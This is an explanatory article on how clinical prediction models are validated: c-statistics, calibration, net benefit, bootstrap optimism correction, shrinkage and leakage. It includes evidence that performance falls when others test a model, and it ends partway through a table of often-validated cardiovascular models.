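# External validation of clinical prediction models, and what it predicts for AI decision-support tools

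## What does it mean to validate a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that a condition is already present (a diagnostic model) or that an event will occur within a stated time (a prognostic model). Well-known examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease, FRAX for fractures due to osteoporosis and EuroSCORE for death after heart surgery. Validating a model means comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients. Some of these checks are much stronger than others, and a model described in a paper as "validated" may have undergone any of them.

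Far more clinical prediction models are developed than are tested externally. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and notes that very few models reach routine practice. *External validation of prognostic models* (Ramspek, Jager and colleagues, 2021) reports a search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, that found 84,032 records on prediction models up to 2019. Only 4,309 of them, about 5%, mentioned external validation in the title or abstract. The percentage is rough because it comes from a quick keyword search.

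### From a formula to a decision

Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a patient admitted with pneumonia is to die within 30 days. An invented score for this purpose has three predictors: age, confusion and fast breathing. Statisticians fit a weight for each predictor to the records of past patients and arrive at

log-odds of death = −7 + 0.05 × age in years + 1.0 if confused + 0.9 if breathing fast

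The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. If L is the log-odds, the risk is 1 / (1 + e^−L). For an 80-year-old who is confused and breathing fast, L is −1.1 and the risk is 25%. For a 60-year-old with neither sign, L is −4 and the risk is about 2%. A machine-learning model may replace this short sum with millions of weights that nobody can interpret, but it also outputs a risk.

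The predicted risk becomes decision support once somebody attaches an action to it. The reporting guideline *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual actions: referring a patient for more tests, monitoring a disease or treatment, and starting a treatment or a change of lifestyle. The invented hospital might move every patient with a risk of 10% or more to a ward with closer monitoring. That threshold contains a value judgement. A risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so the hospital is accepting up to nine unnecessary transfers for each patient who was in danger. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) insist in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be chosen by medical reasoning like this, not by searching for the cut-off that gives the best value of some statistic.

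### Discrimination: does the model rank patients correctly?

Discrimination is the extent to which a model predicts higher risks for patients who have the event than for those who do not. Here are six patients from the invented hospital.

| Patient | Age | Confused | Breathing fast | Predicted risk | One tenth of that risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | yes | yes | 35% | 3.5% | died |
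| B | 80 | yes | yes | 25% | 2.5% | survived |
| C | 84 | no | yes | 13% | 1.3% | died |
| D | 70 | yes | no | 8% | 0.8% | survived |
| E | 70 | no | no | 3% | 0.3% | survived |
| F | 60 | no | no | 2% | 0.2% | survived |

Two patients died and four survived, which makes eight pairs of one death and one survivor. Patient A had a higher predicted risk than all four survivors, so four pairs are in the right order. Patient C had a higher predicted risk than D, E and F but a lower one than B, which adds three. The c-statistic is the share of pairs in the right order, here seven out of eight, or 0.875. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, the name machine-learning papers tend to use. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

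Rules of thumb for a good c-statistic differ. Ramspek and colleagues call 0.6 rather poor and 0.8 good, while Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point out that 0.6 may be high when the outcome is hard to predict. The second view seems safer because the c-statistic depends on the patients as well as the model, and similar patients are harder to rank.

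The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If a programming error divided every risk in the table by ten, all eight pairs would keep their order and the c-statistic would still be 0.875. But no patient would reach the 10% threshold, so nobody would get closer monitoring. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) make the same point with prostate cancer in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A man whose risk of an aggressive tumour is 40% is told that it is 4%, so he declines a biopsy he needs.

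### Calibration: are the risks themselves right?

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the proportion of patients who have the event. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event. Checking this requires larger groups of patients, since six are far too few.

The crudest check is calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. If the pneumonia score gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 12%, it predicts 120 deaths. If 60 die, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.5, and the predicted risks are on average twice as high as they should be.

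The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread too widely or too narrowly. An analyst fits a regression to the test patients' outcomes, with the model's log-odds as the only predictor. The coefficient is the slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In the invented score, the odds of death for the 80-year-old above are about 18 times those of the 60-year-old. If the slope were 0.5, the true ratio would be the square root of 18, a little over 4.

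Neither figure is enough alone, as two worked examples by Riley and colleagues show. One model, built on 2,188 heart-attack patients, predicted death within 30 days. In 38,642 other patients from the same clinical trial, its c-statistic of 0.81 and observed-to-expected ratio of 1.01 looked fine, but its slope was 0.72, and it exaggerated the risk of the sickest patients. A second model, which predicted the return of breast cancer, had a slope close to 1, at 1.10, but 27% more recurrences occurred than it predicted. Statisticians therefore ask for a calibration plot, a curve of observed against predicted risk over the whole range. The plot can also be reassuring, as it was for the heart-attack model, which was accurate for risks up to about 15%, where doctors would plausibly set a threshold. Above that, whether a patient's risk is high or very high may not change the treatment.

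A model that ranks patients well but gets their risks wrong is common enough in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE performed over 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk of death in hospital was 5.6% and the observed rate was 4.1%. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the observed rate had fallen to 2.8%. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only discrimination would have missed the growing overestimation of risk.

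Miscalibration can also make the model with the higher AUC the worse choice. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and a version of Framingham, in an external test on 2 million British patients. Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 would select.

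### Net benefit: does acting on the model help?

Net benefit puts the consequences of right and wrong decisions into one figure. It is the proportion of patients whom the model correctly flags, minus the proportion whom it wrongly flags, with the second weighted by the odds at the decision threshold t:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

By this measure, a model is worth using if it has a higher net benefit than both treating everybody and treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

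ADNEX, for example, is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues ran it on 894 women awaiting surgery, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without. Its net benefit was therefore 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery, which requires no model. The difference is equivalent to finding one or two extra cancers per 100 women, even though the model had an excellent c-statistic of 0.91. Operating on everyone is hard to beat at such a low threshold when almost half the women have cancer, and the c-statistic does not reflect this.

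### The ladder of tests

Apparent performance is the easiest figure to obtain, because developers measure it on the data they used to build the model. It tends to overestimate how well the model will perform on new patients, especially when the dataset is small, because the model fits chance patterns in the original patients as well as patterns that hold for others.

Internal validation estimates how well a model performs in the population it came from. Developers may test the model on a randomly held-back part of the data, rotate which part is held back (cross-validation), or rebuild the model many times on resampled patients (bootstrapping). Papers sometimes call a random split an independent test, a label that Collins and colleagues reject because both parts come from one dataset. They also warn that a disappointed researcher can split the data again until the result improves.

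External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from another time, place or setting. Analysts who re-estimate the weights on the new patients are testing a different model. A temporal validation might take a score built on patients from 2010 to 2015 and apply it at the same hospital to patients from 2015 to 2020. Ramspek and colleagues place this midway between internal and external validation, because so much else stays the same. A geographic validation applies the model in another region or country. A validation in a different setting might take a score built in general practice and apply it in a hospital, where patients are sicker and have already passed through one round of selection. As the new patients differ more from the original ones, the test becomes less about whether the result can be reproduced and more about whether the model works for other kinds of patients.

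The word "validation" can mislead readers who come from computing. The TRIPOD+AI statement notes that in machine learning, "validation data" can mean the data developers use to tune a model during development. A product "validated" in that sense may never have been tested on patients from outside the development data.

Independent validation is external validation by people who neither built nor sell the model. Separate researchers are less tempted to adjust the formula until the new results look good, and have less reason to leave a poor result unpublished. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes publication bias in this field as almost certain, with mostly favourable external validations being published. This is the judgement of experienced statisticians, and the paper gives no count. It also describes specific obstacles: journals prefer new models to tests of old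 ones, and some developers keep the formula secret for commercial reasons, so nobody else can test it.

One external validation gives only one of the many results a model could produce in new settings, and even a long run of good results leaves some doubt about the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite a model for death from covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled c-statistic was 0.77, but in a new cohort it could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89.

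The last step is a trial of the model's effect on care. Researchers randomly assign some doctors to use the model and others to work without it, then compare their patients' outcomes. Ramspek and colleagues report that such studies are "hardly ever performed". Measuring accuracy cannot replace them, because using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. If doctors use a score to identify patients in danger and save them, the predicted deaths do not occur and the score looks wrong. Worse, a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients through a self-fulfilling prophecy, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show. For instance, doctors might withhold a treatment from patients with a poor forecast, who then do badly, as predicted, because they did not receive it.

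### Optimism and the validation gap

Optimism and the validation gap are easy to confuse. Optimism is apparent performance minus the performance expected in new patients from the same population. The validation gap is the whole difference between the performance developers report and the performance measured in an independent test.

Suppose the makers of the pneumonia score report a c-statistic of 0.85, measured on their own patients. Bootstrapping suggests that it would be 0.82 in new patients at the same hospital. A team in another city then tests the score and gets 0.74. The validation gap is 0.11, and optimism explains 0.03 of it. The other 0.08 must have other causes. The second city's patients may be more like one another, its nurses may count breaths differently, or treatment may have changed in the meantime. The makers may also have published the best of several results. Chance plays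 a part too if either group was small. If the makers had reported the corrected 0.82, the gap would be 0.08 and optimism would explain none of it.

Developing the model on more patients from the original hospital will reduce optimism, but it does little about differences in scanners, referral patterns or the definition of "confused" at another hospital.

### Language-model tools and agents

A language-model tool is a decision-support product that uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, to write its answers. A doctor types in a question or a case and gets back prose, perhaps a list of likely diagnoses or a suggested dose. An agent is a language-model tool that chooses its own next steps, such as asking the patient another question, ordering a test or searching the records. These tools often give no probability, so there is nothing to plot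 for calibration. Their performance is usually reported as accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or cases with a set way of scoring the answers.

Benchmark accuracy and the c-statistic are different mathematically, but people use both as a single number to rank competing products and report in the abstract. They also leave out much the same information. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless referral as one error each, and it doesn't show whether a confident answer deserves more trust than a hesitant one. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX so that its risks matched the outcomes better, its classification accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The adjusted model caught more of the cancers but also produced more false alarms. The 10% threshold was meant to favour that trade, but accuracy fell because the extra false alarms outnumbered the extra cancers caught.

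## Why does a model look better on the data that built it?

Optimism arises because a model's weights partly reflect chance patterns in the patients used to build it, which statisticians call overfitting. For example, if a few confused patients in the pneumonia sample happened to be unusually robust, the weight for confusion would be too low. The model would fit those patients better but underestimate the risk for other confused patients.

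### Events and candidate predictors

The amount of overfitting depends largely on how many patients had the event and how many predictors the developers tried. The total number of patients can be misleading, because a thousand records with only 20 deaths contain little information about who dies. Statisticians therefore use events per variable, which is the number of events divided by the number of candidate predictors. A dataset with 100 deaths and 10 candidate predictors has 10 events per variable.

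The accepted minimum was long ten outcome events per predictor. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) traces this rule to a 1996 study and lists later proposals: 10 to 20 to avoid overfitting, 20 for an accurate c-statistic, and as few as 5 when the predictors are only weakly correlated and the fitting method shrinks the weights toward zero. The spread suggests that no single ratio is right. A fixed ratio gives the same sample size for ten strong predictors as for ten weak ones, although the strong ones need fewer patients.

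The count of predictors has to include every one the developers tried, even those they dropped, because chance patterns in the sample helped determine which ones they kept. The simulation study *Internal and external validation of predictive models* (2003) used records of 555 feverish children, 120 of whom had bacterial infections, and selected statistically significant predictors from a set of 57. That is about two infections per candidate predictor, regardless of how many the final model kept.

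Collins and colleagues showed how large this effect can be with data from CRASH-2, a trial in 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They built models on random subsets of 200 to 10,000 patients. Each model had four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten that were noise. A subset of 200 contains about 30 deaths, or two per predictor. In small subsets the apparent c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, whereas a model built on all the patients reached 0.815. In very large subsets the optimism was negligible.

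The effect is smaller in a reasonably sized dataset, but it can still change which model looks best. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021) compared two models predicting death within 30 days in 2,188 heart-attack patients. The apparent c-statistic was 0.819 with eight predictors (16.9 events per variable) and 0.832 with 17 predictors (7.5 events per variable). After correction for optimism, the c-statistics were 0.810 and 0.811, so nearly all of the larger model's apparent advantage was optimism.

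### Harrell's bootstrap correction

Those corrected figures come from a bootstrap procedure associated with the biostatistician Frank Harrell. Ideally, developers would measure optimism by testing the model on thousands of new patients from the same population. They rarely have such patients, so they draw new samples from the original patients as if those were the whole population.

1. Build the model on all the patients and measure its apparent performance.
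2. Draw a resample of the same size from these patients, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Build a new model on the resample, repeating everything that was done with the data the first time, including the choice of predictors.
4. Score the new model on the resample and then on the original patients. The difference is one estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500), average the differences, and subtract the average from the apparent performance.

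Suppose a score has an apparent c-statistic of 0.82. The models built on resamples average 0.84 on their own resamples and 0.79 on the original patients. The optimism is 0.84 − 0.79 = 0.05, and the corrected c-statistic is 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77. The resampled models do better on their own data than the original model does on its own because each resample contains only about 63% of the patients, some of them several times, and repeated patients are easier to fit. Developers then discard the resampled models, and the hospital would still use the original score but expect a c-statistic of 0.77 from it.

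The overlap between a resample and the original data also weakens the method. In step 4, well over half of the patients used to test the resampled model were also used to build it, so the test is easier than one on new patients. Two variants, the .632 and .632+ estimators, give extra weight to the patients left out of each resample. Iba and colleagues found that the three methods performed similarly at roughly ten or more events per variable. In smaller samples all three were biased, and not consistently in the same direction.

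Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, proved that Harrell's bootstrap correction can remain biased however many resamples the analyst draws, when the number of predictors is a fixed fraction of the number of patients. Their proof concerns ordinary logistic regression with normally distributed predictors. If the predictors are very weak and few relative to the number of patients, about 29% of the optimism in the AUC remains after correction. They also calculated the bias for 38 combinations of event rate, predictor strength and number of predictors, and the corrected AUC was too high in every one, by as much as 0.10.

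### Shrinking the weights

Bootstrapping gives a more honest figure for the model but leaves the model as it was. An overfitted model also needs repair, because its high risks are too high and its low risks too low. The simplest repair is to multiply every weight by the same number below 1, the shrinkage factor. Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie proposed a quick formula for it:

shrinkage factor = (model chi-squared − number of parameters) / model chi-squared

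The model chi-squared measures how much better the model fits the data than a formula that gives every patient the same risk. Each parameter, meaning a weight estimated from the data, adds about 1 to the chi-squared on average by luck, even if its predictor is useless. If a model with 12 parameters has a chi-squared of 60, luck accounts for about 12 of the 60. The shrinkage factor is the remaining share, 48/60, or 0.80.

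In the invented pneumonia score, a shrinkage factor of 0.80 would reduce the weights for age, confusion and fast breathing from 0.05, 1.0 and 0.9 to 0.04, 0.8 and 0.72. The analyst would then adjust the constant until the average predicted risk matched the death rate again. The odds of death for the confused 80-year-old who is breathing fast would fall from 18 times those of the healthier 60-year-old to about 10 times. Uniform shrinkage improves calibration but does not change the c-statistic.

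Here too, *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* specifies that the number of parameters must include those for every candidate predictor. If the developers started with 12 predictors, kept three, and entered only those three in the formula with a chi-squared of, say, 54, they would get a reassuring 0.94.

Planners can also use the formula to work out how many patients a study needs. A common target is a factor of at least 0.9, which for 12 parameters requires a chi-squared of at least 120. The part due to luck stays at about 12 however large the study is, while the real part grows in proportion to the number of patients. The real part would have to rise from 48 to 108, so the study would need a little over twice as many patients.

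The formula is a fairly rough rule of thumb. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, tested it in thousands of simulated scenarios, each with a million extra patients in whom they could measure the shrinkage the model needed. The formula shrank too little where good discrimination was achievable (a c-statistic between 0.80 and 0.85) and too much where the c-statistic could reach only 0.60 to 0.65. The median error, averaged over repeated datasets within a scenario, was 0.032. Developers can also obtain the factor from the bootstrap, by averaging the calibration slopes of the resampled models in the original patients, and this reduced the median error to 0.007.

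Even the bootstrap factor is right only on average. Pate and colleagues found that in small datasets, the shrinkage a model needed varied a great deal from sample to sample, and the estimates didn't follow it closely. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) similarly concludes that shrinkage brings the average calibration slope nearer to 1 but makes the slope of any one model less predictable. Developers therefore can't rely on shrinkage to make up for having too few patients.

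### Bootstrap, cross-validation or a single split?

The most familiar internal check is to set aside a random part of the data, often 30%, and test the model on it. In a small dataset, this weakens both the model and the test. If developers split 200 CRASH-2 patients this way, they build the model on 140, which makes it worse than one built on all 200, and test it on 60, of whom about nine will have died. The c-statistic then depends on how the model ranks those nine against the 51 survivors. When Collins and colleagues repeated such splits 500 times, the results in small datasets varied widely and were on average lower than what the model could achieve with ample data. Testing on only 10% of the patients increased the variation.

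With a very large dataset, splitting the data does little harm, but there is also little optimism to detect. Splitting makes the most sense when a model takes too long to rebuild hundreds of times, as some deep-learning models do, or when data-sharing rules prevent developers from combining two databases.

Cross-validation uses the data better than a single split into training and test sets. The analyst divides the patients into, say, ten groups, builds a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The analyst can then build the final model on all the patients. The results still depend on how the patients were divided, so analysts often repeat the whole process with new groups and average the results.

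Methods that reuse all the patients' data mostly do better in comparisons on real data. Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues judged split-sample validation inefficient and recommended the bootstrap for logistic regression in *Internal validation of predictive models* (2001). Smith, Seaman and colleagues compared methods on British Down syndrome screening records and Scottish pregnancy records in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (2014). Repeated cross-validation and bootstrapping gave unbiased c-statistics and were about equally accurate, while sample splitting and unrepeated cross-validation gave c-statistics that were biased, less accurate or both.

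That preference for the bootstrap rests on regression models with modest numbers of predictors, and may not hold for flexible machine learning. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) built a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit (*Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*). Their data included 9.6 million visits and more than a hundred predictors, but suicides followed only 2,318 of the visits. They checked each internal estimate of the model's performance against 3.75 million later visits.

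| How the AUC was estimated | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap correction, model built on all visits | 0.88 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Cross-validation, model built on all visits | 0.83 | 0.81–0.85 |
| Held-out half, model built on the other half | 0.85 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Later visits, either model | 0.81 | 0.77–0.85 |

Changes over time could explain some of the difference from the last row. For example, the share of visits with a recent depression questionnaire on file rose from 13.5% to 43.3%. Such changes can't explain the 0.05 gap between the bootstrap and cross-validation figures, because both describe the same model in the same period. A likely reason for that gap is the overlap described above, which matters more when a model is flexible enough to memorise individual patients. Cross-validation is the safer choice for this type of model.

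### Leakage

All these methods assume that the predictors contain only what a doctor would know when making the prediction. Leakage means that this assumption is false, or that information from the test patients was used to build the model. One published model, for instance, predicted hypertension partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. The bootstrap can't detect this problem. The drugs go with the diagnosis in every resample and in the original data, so the model scores about equally well on both and appears to have almost no optimism. An external validation on old records could also miss the problem if those records list the drugs. The model fails only when a doctor uses it on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet and so haven't been prescribed the drugs.

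The hypertension model is one of the cases surveyed in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023). Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that reported errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields, including medicine. They found leakage in all 17 fields, and the errors affected 294 studies. Their 2022 preprint, which had nearly the same title, gave a total of 329. That total included all 62 studies in one radiology review, whereas Princeton University's later online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, counts 16 of them as affected. By May 2024, the list had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields.

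Kapoor and Narayanan describe their total as a lower bound, since most of the reviews were based only on the papers and not the code. The total also can't be used as a failure rate, because they looked for papers that reported errors. Individual reviews give a better idea of how common the problem is. One review in the Princeton list found that 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology studies had chosen their predictors using the test patients as well as the training patients, and a radiology review found leakage or related errors in 39 of 50. Papers in prestigious journals can have leakage too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, by the same two researchers, mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

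The survey defines leakage broadly, with eight types, and some of them are failures to do internal validation properly. Two examples are having no test data, which amounts to reporting apparent performance, and choosing predictors on the whole dataset before splitting it. A bootstrap that repeats every modelling step would deal with both. It would not help with a predictor that reveals the outcome, or with a sample that omits the hard cases, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline diagnoses. Duplicate records and repeated scans of the same patient inflate the result if they fall on both sides of a split, but the analyst can prevent that by keeping all of a patient's records together. The counterpart in language models is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data.

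### Choices outside the loop

The bootstrap can only correct for the steps that the analyst repeats in each resample. A researcher might start with 100 predictors that are all noise, pick the five that best separate patients who died from those who survived, and then bootstrap a model with those five. The correction accounts for the luck in estimating the five weights, but not for the much larger luck in choosing the five predictors, because the researcher chose them before resampling.

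Researchers still leave predictor selection out of the bootstrap, sometimes openly. *Predicting clinically actionable metagenomic next-generation sequencing in sepsis through dynamic inflammatory trajectories* had 72 patients with complete data and drew 1,000 resamples, but did not repeat the screening and selection of predictors. The paper acknowledges that the corrected figures hold only for the predictors already chosen. By contrast, *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* describes repeating every step, from screening candidates to estimating weights, in each of 1,000 resamples. Both studies can truthfully report a bootstrap-corrected AUC, but a reader who sees only the abstract can't tell whether the correction accounts for predictor selection.

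Automatic selection can be repeated because it is code. But a team may also make many other choices after looking at the results, such as redefining the outcome, dropping some awkward patients or switching from regression to a random forest. These choices can't be rerun in a loop, and often nobody has recorded them.

### Selective reporting

Even perfectly corrected performance estimates mislead if readers see only the best ones. Suppose 20 teams each build a model whose true c-statistic is 0.70, and each team's unbiased estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.76 on average. If only that team publishes, the published figure will be about 0.06 too high, even though no team made a mistake.

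Unpublished models are hard to count, so the evidence for publication bias is indirect. One approach is to check whether small studies with poor results are missing. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a review of models that predict the return of a facial pain disorder after surgery, found AUCs between 0.726 and 0.991 in the development data, with a strong surplus of high values. The review treats this surplus as a sign of publication bias or small-study effects. Small-study effects are hard to rule out here, because overfitting alone would give small studies higher apparent AUCs.

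Papers often call an AUC acceptable, good or excellent if it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. These thresholds have no scientific basis, so there is no reason for AUCs to cluster on one side of them. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, tested whether they do. They searched more than 19 million PubMed abstracts and extracted 306,888 AUC values from 96,986 of them. They excluded confidence limits, sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide, and compared the counts with a smooth curve. They found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and shortfalls just below. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest value in each abstract. Rounding to 0.7 or 0.8 can't explain it, because they had excluded values with one decimal place.

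White and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to researchers who reanalyse their data until the AUC passes a threshold, for instance by trying several cut-points for a predictor or several random splits. They found similar peaks in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that doesn't select papers for novelty or impact, which suggests that editors are not the main cause. This finding doesn't show whether authors adjusted their weaker models or never submitted them, since either would leave a gap below the threshold.

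The peaks are also a poor measure of how large the inflation is. Moving an AUC from 0.79 to 0.81 adds to a visible peak but hardly matters to patients, while inflating one from 0.70 to 0.86 would not show up as a peak at any threshold. White and colleagues think such practices probably explain some of the fall in performance when others test a published model, but their data can't show how much.

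## How far does performance fall when others test a model?

In the large reviews, a model's AUC typically falls by 0.03 to 0.05 when researchers test it on patients from another time or place. Individual results vary widely, and they cover only the minority of models that have been tested this way.

In *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015) looked for external validations of 127 newly published models. They found one for 32 models (25%), and one by entirely different authors for 22 (17%). They estimated a 16% probability that different authors would validate a model within five years. On external validation, the median change in AUC was −0.05. Nineteen models lost at least 0.03 and none gained that much. If these changes were due to chance alone, gains and losses of that size would be about equally common.

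### Discrimination above chance

A loss of 0.05 matters more for a weak model than for a strong one. Measured from 0.5, the level of guessing, a model that drops from 0.60 to 0.55 has lost half of its ability to rank patients, while one that drops from 0.90 to 0.85 has lost an eighth. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, therefore expressed each change as a share of the discrimination above chance that the model had in its derivation data, the data its developers built it on:

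change = (validation AUC − derivation AUC) / (derivation AUC − 0.5)

The invented pneumonia score fell from 0.85 to 0.74 in the second city, so the change is −0.11/0.35, or −31%. A change of −100% would mean the model had become useless for ranking patients, and a positive change means it did better than in the derivation data.

Wessler and colleagues took 1,382 cardiovascular models, published between 1990 and March 2015, from a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. They screened papers citing these models up to March 2017 and found 2,030 external validations, but none for 807 of the models (58%). The median AUC was 0.77 at derivation and 0.73 at validation. The median rescaled change was −11.1%, and the middle half of the changes ran from −32.4% to +2.7%. A rescaled loss of 11.1% would lower an AUC of 0.77 to 0.74.

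Putting the two median AUCs into the formula gives a different answer, −0.04/0.27, or −15%. Three invented models show how this can happen.

| Model | Derivation AUC | Validation AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.72 | +10% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | −50% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.86 | −10% |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.72 | −10% |

The median of the three changes is −10%, but the change between the medians is −0.08/0.30, or −27%. The second figure compares model B's derivation AUC with model A's validation AUC, so it isn't the change in any single model's performance.

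The two medians in the Tufts data also come from different collections. The 0.77 matches the median for all models in the registry, tested or not, counting each once. The 0.73 counts every validation, so a model tested 94 times has 94 times the weight of one tested once. Both AUCs were available for only 1,147 of the 1,846 validations in the main analysis, according to the project's full report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* (2021). The −11.1% is the better summary because each change compares a model with itself.

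The published paper's abstract overstates how often performance fell. It reports a fall in 81% of validations, or 1,333, but the results section counts 795 falls and 352 validations with an AUC at or above the original, so performance fell in 69% of the 1,147 pairs. Subtracting those 352 from all 1,685 validations with an AUC gives 1,333, so the abstract's figure seems to include 538 validations that had no derivation AUC to compare. The 69% should be compared with about half, the share of tests that would come out lower by chance if models performed equally well everywhere.

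### Similar and dissimilar patients

Performance fell more when the new patients differed more from the original ones. For the ten most studied conditions, two clinicians compared the patients in each validation with those the developers had used, without knowing the model's original AUC. They looked at where and when the patients were recruited, who was eligible, how they were treated, and how long they were followed. They called a validation closely related if it used part of the developers' own data, held out by time or place, and distantly related if there were clinically important differences, such as when a model built on heart-attack patients who received clot-dissolving drugs was tested on patients whose arteries were opened with a balloon.

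The Tufts group also ran 158 tests of its own, using patient records from clinical trials. The tests covered 108 models for acute coronary syndrome, heart failure and the onset of cardiovascular disease.

| New patients | Published validations | Median change | Tufts tests on trial data | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | −3.7% | none | – |
| Related | 862 | −9.0% | 57 | −30% |
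| Distantly related | 717 | −17.2% | 101 | −55% |

With the losses seen on trial data, a model with an AUC of 0.77 would fall to 0.69 among related patients and 0.62 among distantly related ones. Part of the extra loss occurs because trials tend to admit a narrow range of patients, who are harder to rank. A hospital with a more ordinary mix of patients should probably expect a smaller fall. But the published validations may be too favourable, since researchers can choose which results to submit, whereas the Tufts group reported on all the models it could match to a trial.

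These figures measure only how well the models rank patients. Just 53% of the published validations reported any check of calibration, and 86% of the models in the registry had no information on calibration in outside data. In the tests on trial data, which measured calibration, the median model's predictions were off by an average of half the overall event rate, or six percentage points if 12% of patients have the event.

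The Tufts group then calculated net benefit at three decision thresholds: half the event rate, the event rate and twice the event rate. The model matched or beat both treating everybody and treating nobody at all three thresholds in only 22 of 132 evaluations (17%). The thresholds were arbitrary, and a doctor would use only one. In acute coronary syndrome, for example, every model was beneficial at the event rate, but 32% were harmful at half that rate.

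### When the developers do the testing

Developers report better results from external validations of their models than other people do. Wessler and colleagues compared 204 validations published in the same paper as the model with 849 published elsewhere by people who had no part in building it. The rescaled change in AUC was 9.8 percentage points more favourable in the developers' papers (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 14.2). The paper describes this as a 9.8% higher AUC, but the figure refers to the rescaled change. For a model with a derivation AUC of 0.77, it amounts to a difference in AUC of about 0.026.

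Part of this advantage arises because developers tend to test on patients like their own. After adjustment for patient similarity, data source and several other features, the difference shrank to 5.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 11.9. Another 94 validations involved at least one developer but appeared in a later paper. Their results were 7.3 points more favourable before adjustment and 5.1 after, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Siontis and colleagues found only a small difference in their sample, with a median AUC change of −0.04 when the authors overlapped and −0.05 when they did not.

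The unadjusted figure of 9.8 points is more useful to a hospital deciding how far to discount a developer's test, because choosing similar patients is one reason such a test is easier. The adjusted figure could help show whether developers also get better results for other reasons, such as leaving poor results unpublished, but it is too imprecise to settle that question.

### One model, many results

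A median fall in performance is a poor guide to how a model will do at the next hospital. The table shows six of the ten most often validated models.

| Model | Condition | Validations | Derivation AUC | Median validation AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic EuroSCORE | Heart surgery | 94 | not reported | 0.75 | 0.48–0.90 |
| GRACE | Acute coronary syndrome | 53 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.95 |
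| STS (valve) | Heart surgery | 51 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.45–0.85 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | Arrhythmia | 45 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.93 |
| CHADS2 | Arrhythmia | 37 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.87 |
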